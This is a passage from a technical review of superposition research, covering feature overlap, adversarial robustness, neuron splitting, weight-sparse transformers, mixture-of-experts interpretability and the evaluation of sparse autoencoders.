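None of these studies isolates overlap as a cause of side effects in a large model. A direct test would compare steering towards a concept along its original direction with steering along the same direction after removing its overlap with particular neighbours, at the same effective strength. If those neighbours' behaviour changed only with the original direction, overlap would be the likely cause.

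### Removing a misleading cue

The best case for editing with latents comes from removing features instead of amplifying them. Turning a latent off avoids one of the main problems with steering, which is pushing the latent above its normal range. SHIFT (Marks et al., 2025) turns latents off to correct a classifier that relies on the wrong information.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish two professions using a language model's activations. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers found the latents that most affected the classifier's output, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. A person read examples for each latent and turned off those that seemed irrelevant to profession, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma.

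They tested the result on data in which gender no longer predicted profession. The table gives the *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession it handled worst.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Turn off the same number of random latents | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrain the classifier | 89.0 | 92.9 |
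| Train a classifier on balanced data | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Turning off random latents made no difference, so the improvement depended on which latents the person chose. The edit also seems to have left most of the information about profession in place, because a retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Without retraining, the result for Gemma was much weaker, and its accuracy for one group was 50 per cent, the same as guessing between the two professions.

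Latents also did better than neurons when the researchers used balanced data to decide what to remove. Worst-group accuracy was 62.9 per cent in Pythia and 56.7 per cent in Gemma with latents, compared with 41.5 and 5.6 per cent with neurons. We would expect this if neurons mix gender with profession and latents separate them. But the researchers set the latents to zero and the neurons to their average values, so the comparison changed both the type of unit and the method of removal.

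Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on one dataset with one misleading cue, and the person applying it had to know that gender was the problem. The Gemma classifier used the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement. A rival method that builds a new classifier from 20 chosen keywords had a worst-group accuracy of 67.7 per cent in Pythia and 86.7 per cent in Gemma. This was worse than SHIFT without retraining in Pythia, but much better in Gemma. Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with removing a single gender direction learned from labelled examples. That comparison would be the hardest test of whether monosemantic latents make cleaner edits, because supervised directions often beat latents at detecting and steering towards named concepts.

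## Whether overlap makes a network easier to disturb

Steering changes a network's activations directly, but someone who can change only the input may also be able to disturb the network, by choosing an input on which normally harmless overlaps cause errors. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. For example, slight changes to a photograph's pixels can make a classifier label a truck as a car. Overlap between feature directions is one proposed cause of these errors. If it is a major cause, perpendicular directions could make networks more robust as well as easier to explain.

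### How small contributions add up

In the earlier Christmas example, the network detects Christmas when the readout is above 0.35. Suppose 400 unrelated features each overlap with the Christmas direction by 0.1, and a text activates none of them. An attacker raises each feature by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.001 to the readout, but together they add 0.4, so the network detects Christmas. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the readout by about 0.02. A threshold that easily filters out accidental interference can therefore fail when an attacker coordinates the changes.

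Treated as one vector, the 400 small changes have length 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. A change of the same length to the Christmas feature itself would raise the readout by only 0.2, which is below the threshold and half the increase from the attack through unrelated features.

In general, if δ_j is the change in feature j, the readout of feature i shifts by Σ_j (w_i·w_j) δ_j. For a change of total length ε, the shift is largest when each δ_j is proportional to the overlap w_i·w_j. It then equals

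ε √(Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²) = ε/√C_i

where C_i is the feature's capacity, its share of a dimension. A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, so the shift is at most ε, and the attacker can achieve it only by really changing that feature. If 100 features share 20 dimensions equally, each has a capacity of 1/5 and the largest shift is about 2.2ε. A random change of the same length would typically shift the readout by about 0.22ε.

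A layer that tolerates occasional mistakes is vulnerable to attack. Under Vompa's result on layer width, readouts are very likely to be accurate for any one set of active features, but an attacker can search for sets that produce inaccurate ones.

Real attackers change pixels or words, so they must find changes that have the right effects on features. They may also have several layers to exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that features wrongly activated in one layer can interfere with features in the next, so errors can build up.

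### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with their toy network, which compresses and rebuilds sparse features. They made the features sparser so that the network would store more of them. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable. Its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They used the original attack, which targets each output feature in turn and keeps the most damaging result. Features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at r ≈ 0.99. Such a close relationship is unsurprising given the formula above, since storing more features per dimension leaves each with less capacity.

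In their main experiments, Gorton and Lewis used a more conventional attack, which follows the gradient of the total reconstruction error and changes the input by a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the number of features per dimension does not fully explain it. They suspect that some arrangements are easier to attack than others.

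Making features sparser also changes the inputs that the attacks start from. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active and can pass on a small change. If so, the experiment underestimates the effect of superposition.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where it is possible to check whether an attack has changed the correct answer. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses all the inputs into an m-dimensional vector h and gives each class c a score w_c·h. An attack succeeds only if the network changes its answer while the correct answer stays the same.

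To make the network choose class t instead of class s, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, (w_t − w_s)·h. In these networks, the direction along which a class's inputs enter the layer was nearly the same as the direction of its readout. The most effective change to the inputs of class c is then proportional to

w_c·(w_t − w_s)

If all the class directions are perpendicular, this is zero for every class except s and t. When they overlap, the attacker can also use the inputs of unrelated classes.

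The signs of the overlaps matter as well as their sizes. In an example from the paper, classes s and t have the directions w_s = (1, 0) and w_t = (0, 1). If a third class has the direction (1, 1)/√2, changing its inputs affects both scores equally and doesn't help the attacker. If its direction is (1, −1)/√2, lowering its inputs lowers the score of s and raises the score of t. An attack of length ε can then change the difference between the scores by 2ε instead of about 1.4ε. The squared overlaps are the same in both cases, so a measure that ignores sign can't distinguish them.

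Stevinson and colleagues compared these predictions with attacks found by projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's loss while limiting the size of the change. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of about zero.

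We expect a close match here because the search follows the gradient, and in a linear network the predicted change is the gradient of the score difference. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a more demanding test. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes had a similarity of 0.79 to the predicted change, and one that searches using only the network's scores had a similarity of 0.55.

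The best evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability comes from removing it. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
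|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes could make a network easier to attack even without overlap, because the scores of the leading classes may be closer together. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions had an accuracy of 87.2 per cent, while the one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions had 11.1 per cent.

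In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to be perpendicular to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

### Why one attack can work on several networks

An attack designed for one network often works on another, which is called *transfer*. Overlap could explain this, because two networks with the same arrangement of directions, apart from a rotation, have the same inner products and therefore the same best attack.

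Toy networks trained from different random seeds arrange their features more similarly when the inputs are correlated. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks also transferred between these networks more often. When inputs were uncorrelated, 5 per cent of attacks transferred. This rose to 33 per cent when inputs were correlated in pairs and 98 per cent when a global pattern of correlations linked them. An attack that relies on interference in one network can have the opposite effect in a network whose directions overlap differently.

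Structural overlap, which reflects relationships in the data, may therefore give separately trained networks the same weakness.

### From toy networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They placed a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. To see whether overlap shaped the attacks, they used the overlaps to predict how each attack would change the scores of classes other than s and t, and compared the predictions with the actual changes. One attack that changed the model's classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

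| Width | Average size of overlap | Correlation with predicted effects | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on blurred or noisy images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Overlap predicts an attack's side effects well when the layer is narrow. Some of this is unavoidable, because any movement in a two-dimensional layer that favours "car" over "truck" must also change most of the other scores. The researchers found the same trend in two other types of image classifier. It also appeared without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, which made the activations vary along fewer dimensions.

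The last column gives much less support to the idea that overlap is the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap by a factor of five but raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width while accuracy under attack barely did. That is reasonable, but the network was also still almost as easy to attack after most of the overlap in this layer was removed. Overlap in earlier layers may be responsible, or the main cause may be something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

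Their explanation of transfer may also apply only to certain networks. Classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly in different runs, with "cat" near "dog". When training started from a network pretrained on millions of images, the classifier was almost perfect on CIFAR-10, but the order of the classes varied between runs. Shared overlaps in the final layer would not explain transfer between networks like these.

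### What robust training does to features

*Adversarial training* makes a network more robust by including attacked inputs in its training data. If overlap is an important cause of vulnerability, this training should reduce overlap. It did in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, where robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average overlap of the robust one. Many robust networks were also harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training probably changed more than the number of features.

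*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that robust networks drop the features that attacks can most easily disrupt. It tests this with 100 artificial features, 30 multiplied by 6 and the other 70 multiplied by 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

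The attack would probably have overwhelmed these weak features whatever their directions. With these settings, its length is roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. The result shows that training can discard features that an attack overwhelms, leaving fewer to share the dimensions, but not that overlap made those features vulnerable. The paper also reports that dropped features had more harmful overlaps, but their vectors have almost no length, so their directions may mean very little.

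Evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations may vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the overlaps were unchanged.

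Attacked images also activated more latents than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351. We would expect this if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. But an SAE might also need more latents for any activations unlike those it was trained on, and a simpler attack raised the number only to 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They estimated this number from how evenly activation is spread across an SAE's latents. If p_j is latent j's share of the total activation, the number of *effective features* is

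F = exp(−Σ_j p_j log p_j)

Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by dividing the number of effective features by the number of neurons. One hundred equally active latents count as 100 effective features. If one of them accounts for half the activation and the other 99 share the rest equally, they count as about 20.

Bereska and colleagues applied adversarial training to several types of image classifier. With only two classes to distinguish, the number of effective features rose by up to 100 per cent. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60 per cent. Networks with one layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. They suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it lose some.

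This could be consistent with Gorton and Lewis's results. Their ResNet18 models had to distinguish 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect the number of features to fall on such a demanding task. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks also had far more features than dimensions.

The measure F ignores the angles between latents, which is an important weakness in a test of overlap. Two equally active latents count the same whether their directions are perpendicular or nearly identical. In toy networks, F correlated well (r = 0.94) with a reference value calculated from the weights, but a robust classifier could have a larger number of effective features without more harmful overlaps. The results are good evidence against a general rule that robust training reduces the number of features, but weaker evidence about whether it reduces interference.

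### Noisy labels and small datasets

Robustness can also mean learning well from poor data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Interpretability* that monosemantic features help with this. They pretrained an image network without labels, then trained a linear classifier on its features using some wrong labels. They compared the network's ordinary features with the latents of an SAE and with features from a network pretrained to have only non-negative outputs, which makes its features sparser and more monosemantic.

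| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE latents | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, none | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-100, 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 54.5% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 44.9% |

A classifier can learn even when 90 per cent of the labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over 99 other classes. The correct label still appears on 10 per cent of a class's images, and each wrong label on only about 1 per cent. A classifier that fits individual examples too closely will miss this pattern.

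The monosemantic features also did better when Zhang and colleagues added noise to the images. Separately, they finetuned the whole network on a tenth of the usual training data. The version with non-negative features fitted the training examples less closely but was 3.9 percentage points more accurate on new images.

The gains are substantial, but monosemanticity may not be the cause. Both alternatives also make the features sparser, which could itself limit overfitting. Comparing these features with equally sparse ones that respond to several unrelated classes would help separate the two explanations.

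Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with a toy example in which one unit stores either x₁ alone or x₁ − x₂. They prove that wrong labels reduce the separation between classes proportionally more for the shared unit. However, each feature in the example is active 80 per cent of the time, and sharing is mainly useful for sparse features. They also conclude that the monosemantic unit separates the classes better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, but this threshold is less meaningful because multiplying a unit by a constant changes their measure of separation.

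According to Shi and colleagues, a later study of language models by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) did not find the same advantage. The study tested classifiers with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the type of input. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did better on some datasets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in all four settings. Adding them to a set of other classifiers did not consistently help either. These results suggest that the benefit is not general, although the study did not directly test Zhang and colleagues' claims about images.

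### Finetuning that spills over

Finetuning on one task can also change unrelated behaviour. Overlap is a possible cause, as it is in steering, because a change along one feature's direction also shifts the readouts of features that overlap with it. Finetuning changes the network's weights, so the effect can carry into every later use. Shi and colleagues note that studies of finetuning link feature overlap to changes in behaviour.

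Zhang and colleagues tested a possible remedy on Llama 2 7B Chat, a language model trained to avoid harmful answers. They modified LoRA, which finetunes a model through small adjustments to its weights, by adding ReLUs so that parts of each adjustment would be inactive on any given input. They finetuned the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. An automatic judge gave average harmfulness scores of 4.83 to the original model, 7.90 to the model after ordinary LoRA, and 3.53 to the model after modified LoRA. The modified version was also slightly more accurate, at 94.8 per cent compared with 92.8.

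The evidence for less spillover is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues finetuned the model to follow general instructions instead, the two methods had almost the same harmfulness scores, 6.12 and 6.04. A second judge found no increase in harmful answers after ordinary LoRA on the film reviews, so there may have been little spillover to prevent. Zhang and colleagues measured how sparse the adjustments were, but not whether they were monosemantic or overlapped less with other features, so the experiment can't show that overlap caused the changes in behaviour.

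### What remains unproven for large models

Superposition is enough to make a small network vulnerable to attack. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, attacks used the predicted overlaps between feature directions and stopped working when the directions were perpendicular. Large models also have overlapping features, and some of their interference patterns may be common across models. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Signal in the Noise* that two small language models share some patterns of interference between unrelated features, and that interventions based on these patterns also affect larger models in predictable ways.

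Nobody has shown how much of a large model's vulnerability comes from overlap. Gorton and Lewis could not test this in ResNet18 because they had no way to control superposition in a real network. A convincing test would compare large networks that are equally accurate on ordinary inputs but differ in how much their features overlap across all layers, not just the last. If the networks with less overlap were much harder to attack, overlap would be a major cause of vulnerability. If they were about as easy to attack, as the image classifiers were when their last layer was widened, making features perpendicular would do little for robustness.

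## What it costs to make features monosemantic

A network might have to give up accuracy to make its feature directions perpendicular, whatever the effect on robustness. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because a layer with a fixed number of dimensions has to drop the features that don't fit if it gives each feature its own direction. How much accuracy the network loses also depends on whether a comparison holds fixed the number of dimensions, the number of weights, the amount of computation or the training data.

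The drawbacks of making features monosemantic also depend on the method. Changing a network's architecture or training objective changes what it learns. Replacing a trained network's activations with a sparse reconstruction leaves the network itself unchanged, but a poor reconstruction loses information that the original activations contain.

### Why extra width can avoid the trade

Suppose a layer has to compute 1,000 features, each of which depends on five features in the previous layer. With 100 neurons per layer, the features have to share neurons, and the connections between the two layers take 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. With 1,000 neurons per layer, every feature can have its own neuron. Each neuron then needs only five non-zero incoming weights, so the wider network has 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 non-zero weights, half as many as the narrower one.

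This works only if each feature depends on few others. If each depended on 100, the wide network would need 100,000 non-zero weights, ten times as many as the narrow one.

The wide network also takes more computation and memory to run. Its full table of connections has a million entries, and the processors that train most networks are fastest at multiplying full tables, including the zeros. Multiplying the full table takes 100 times as much arithmetic as the narrow network needs, and 99.5 per cent of it is multiplication by zero. Software can skip the zeros, but it then has to store the position of each nonzero weight and read numbers from scattered places in memory, which is slow. The wide network has ten times as many activations to store.

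### A new activation function

In 2022, Anthropic introduced the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, an activation function meant to make the neurons of language models easier to read. It multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on all the inputs in the layer:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i × e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

The shares add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of it. This favours features stored on single neurons. In a layer with eight neurons, suppose "French" puts 4 on one neuron and "law" puts 2 on each of four others, so both patterns have length 4. When both features are active, as in a French contract, SoLU reduces the French neuron from 4 to about 2.5 and each law neuron from 2 to about 0.17. The French neuron was twice as large as each law neuron and is now about 15 times as large.

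More neurons became readable in Anthropic's models, but there were signs that superposition persisted elsewhere. The example suggests how it could. After SoLU, layer normalisation shifts and rescales the activations to a standard size. For an English contract, SoLU reduces the four law neurons to 0.44 each, but normalisation then sets them to 1 and the other four neurons to −1, so the law feature is as clear as if SoLU had never shrunk it. A network can therefore still spread features over several neurons, as long as nothing much stronger is active at the same time.

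Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, used SoLU to test whether small image classifiers depend on interference. They focused mainly on networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters, which can run on low-power devices. They built versions of the same overall network with different types of building block, then trained each version on CIFAR-10 with and without SoLU, using the same training settings.

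| Building block | Type of normalisation | Accuracy lost with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck, from MobileNetV2 and V3 | Batch | Nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | Layer | 17% |
| Sandglass, from MobileNeXt | Layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | Batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | Layer | About 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that inverted bottlenecks rely on interference and that ConvNeXt mostly avoids it. This would mean that reducing interference greatly lowers accuracy in one design and barely lowers it in another of similar size. But their own measurements make this doubtful. MobileNetV3's features pointed in mostly separate directions before they added SoLU, and in more similar directions afterwards. If overlap increased, its removal can't explain the lost accuracy. Their version of SoLU also adds a layer normalisation to each block, and testing the normalisation alone would have shown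 how much of the loss it caused.

### Splitting neurons

A better test of extra width is to add neurons without adding weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, did this by splitting each neuron of a small classifier into several copies and dividing the original neuron's inputs among them. Each copy also needs output weights, so they removed the smallest weights until the network had as many non-zero weights as before. They then continued training and compared the result with an unsplit network trained for equally long.

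In one task, a network received 32 on-or-off inputs in eight groups of four, and had to detect whether all the inputs in any group were on. A network with eight hidden neurons was right 78.7 per cent of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised its accuracy to 99.4 per cent when the split kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7 per cent when the split was random.

A random split helps because it is more likely to separate two groups of inputs than to break up one. Two groups of k inputs still collide in a neuron only if all 2k inputs go to the same copy. With α copies, the chance of this is α × α^(−2k), or α^(−(2k−1)), which is 1/128 for groups of four and two copies. The chance that one group stays together is 1/8, so with eight original neurons, an average of one copy can detect each group by itself. A random split therefore removes nearly all the collisions but leaves some groups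 without a detector, which probably explains why it did worse than the informed split.

Kong and colleagues also found gains on four image datasets, mostly using features from a pretrained network as inputs. On CIFAR-100, splitting each of a classifier's 32 neurons into four made it as accurate as an unsplit classifier with 1.2 times as many non-zero weights. Random splits did about as well on images as splits based on estimated features.

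This is good evidence that reducing interference can improve accuracy when the number of non-zero weights is fixed. Neurons' weights overlapped less after splitting, and the networks where overlap fell most tended to improve most. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights generally did worse when the copies shared inputs, so the extra neurons don't explain the whole gain. But random splits also worked, so neurons don't need a single clear meaning for a network to benefit.

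These classifiers were deliberately narrow. The gains shrank as the original network got wider, although they held up better when the number of classes grew too. Kong and colleagues have not tried the method on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The method would save time only with software that handles sparse weights efficiently.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. At most points in the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations.

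To measure how easy the models were to explain, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it accurate, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in an ordinary (dense) model with a similar loss on its training task.

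The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, so it can be described in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

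Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. More training data lowered the models' loss but generally made their circuits larger.

The trade-off is avoided here partly because only non-zero weights are counted. The choice of which weights are non-zero also stores information, and a wider network has more choices. In the example with 1,000 neurons per layer, choosing 5,000 positions out of a million takes about 45,000 bits, or 9 bits for each non-zero weight. Two networks with the same number of non-zero weights can therefore differ in how much they can learn.

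The main drawback is the extra computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. During training, their method calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero, so sparsity saves little computing. They think that better software could narrow the gap, but that networks with scattered non-zero weights will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them easy to explain.

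Even so, the models were not fully monosemantic. Only some parts of the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data, and circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several shared neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful at any network width, or that their models were still too narrow. Their layers had thousands of dimensions, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

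Circuit size is also only an indirect measure of how well people can understand a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in dense models. That matters because the extra connections that overlap creates are a major obstacle to explaining dense networks.

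### Mixtures of experts

Weight-sparse models are slow because their zeros are scattered. A *mixture-of-experts* model groups its unused weights into blocks. It divides a layer into separate networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The processor can skip the other experts and multiply full weight matrices for the ones it uses, though all the experts still take up memory.

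In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. Suppose one neuron serves ten features, each active on a different 1 per cent of inputs. Replacing it with ten dedicated neurons takes ten times as much arithmetic in a dense network, which evaluates every neuron on every input. If a network could evaluate only the neurons it needed, both arrangements would evaluate one neuron on 10 per cent of inputs, and the dedicated neurons would not interfere. Mixture-of-experts models only approximate this, because each expert contains many neurons that are evaluated together.

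Shi and colleagues did not identify a direct test of the prediction, but at least two papers have tested it. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) used a version of the toy network that compresses and rebuilds features. They compared a dense 20-dimensional network with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The networks with experts stored fewer features per dimension than the dense one, and the number fell further with more experts.

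Some of that fall may come from the measure, which divides by the number of experts active at once. This number was higher in the networks with more experts, though the weights in the formula may already account for it. But the division can't explain the difference between the dense network and the four-expert network, which used only one expert at a time.

With the total number of parameters fixed, the mixtures of experts had less superposition than the dense network but a higher loss at every level of sparsity. The gap in loss narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixtures also did less arithmetic on each input, so the comparison wasn't equal. In smaller networks with two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues instead fixed the number of active parameters and let the total grow. Adding experts then reduced both superposition and average loss. They conclude that mixtures of experts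 may be easier to interpret without performing worse, but their results support this only when extra parameters are available.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested the prediction in 12 language models. For 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, they trained probes that could use between 1 and 64 neurons from one expert or one dense layer. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, the concept is not spread over many neurons. Among models with similar numbers of active parameters, probes did better on experts than on dense layers, especially when they could use only one neuron. Models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token had the clearest neurons.

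Having more parameters might explain this, so Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters in total, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion for each token. OLMoE's neurons still detected the concepts better.

However, the probing method favoured the experts in some ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that its router sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Half of the full set of tokens had the concept, but that proportion could be different among the tokens sent to one expert. If 95 per cent of an expert's tokens had the concept, a probe that always predicted the concept would have an F1 score of 0.97. The method also keeps the best expert for each concept, so a model with many experts has more chances to score well. A fairer test would run each expert's neurons on all tokens, counting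 them as inactive when the router skips the expert.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports the same advantage for features related to personalisation, but it uses the same kind of probe and also tests experts only on their own tokens. A neuron that detects one concept well may respond to others too, so neither study proves that the neurons are monosemantic. The evidence still favours the prediction, and it suggests that developers who choose mixtures of experts for efficiency may also get more readable neurons without a further trade-off.

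### Changing the training objective

A training objective can make neurons easier to interpret without changing how many there are. One example is the image networks with non-negative outputs that Zhang and colleagues tested with noisy labels. Ordinary contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. The loss depends only on inner products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs together leaves it unchanged. Training therefore doesn't push features to line up with neurons. Requiring non-negative outputs rules out most of these rotations, because they would make some outputs negative.

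With correct labels, the accuracy of these networks was less than 2 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same type pretrained on the same data. The accuracy gap may be so small because aligning features with neurons doesn't necessarily reduce the number of features a network stores.

Since 2023, Wang and co-authors have argued that networks perform better when training inhibits monosemantic neurons. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. By their account, Wang and co-authors call a neuron monosemantic if only inputs that share one concept activate it, and estimate this from how sparsely it activates. The idea that inhibition helps came from comparing language models of different sizes.

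That comparison used an estimate based on a neuron's input weights w and offset b, namely b‖w‖. In an idealised case where n features share two dimensions and never occur together,

b‖w‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This is 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −2.4 for eight, so a lower value suggests more sharing. Yan and colleagues did not find consistently lower values in larger models, a pattern that would have suggested sharing might be part of what makes them better. Pythia-410M appeared more monosemantic than the much larger Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B appeared less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. They also point out that comparing different models is unreliable because the models may differ in their training.

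They then compared the same model before and after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which finetunes a language model to favour the answers that people prefer. In GPT-2 models, DPO raised the estimate in early layers and lowered it in later ones. The Llama models have no offsets, so Yan and colleagues instead measured how dissimilar their activations are for different inputs. DPO raised this too. They then added a term rewarding dissimilar activations to the training objective, and compared the result with ordinary DPO on the same models and data. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the aim of each test.

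| Model | Test | DPO | DPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Avoiding toxic text | 44.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Reframing negative thoughts | 45.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Avoiding sycophancy | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Avoiding toxic text | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reframing negative thoughts | 78.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Avoiding sycophancy | 13.3 | 17.8 |

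The added term seems to help, although the results depended heavily on which layer it applied to. But it probably doesn't reward monosemantic neurons. Rotating all of a layer's activations together leaves them exactly as dissimilar as before, but may give several meanings to neurons that each had one. Yan and colleagues also tried a penalty on total activation, which encourages sparsity more directly, but it did worse than their own term in eight of nine comparisons. Their term may help because activations that differ more between inputs prevent the model from overfitting to a small set of preferences, as Yan and colleagues also suggest.

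Wang and co-authors want to discourage neurons that respond to few inputs, while Yan and colleagues want different inputs to produce different patterns of activation. A network could do both by giving every input a distinctive pattern spread over many neurons, so the two groups conflict less than they appear to. To settle whether monosemantic neurons help or harm, someone would have to train the same model with both objectives and use one measure of what its neurons respond to.

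### Replacing activations afterwards

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged, so using one to explain a network doesn't have to affect its answers. The answers can get worse when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, because later layers then receive any errors in it. If several layers use reconstructions, each later one starts from activations that the earlier errors have already changed.

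Researchers often report this cost as the share of the loss recovered. They measure the network's loss normally, with the reconstruction in place, and with the layer's activations set to zero:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

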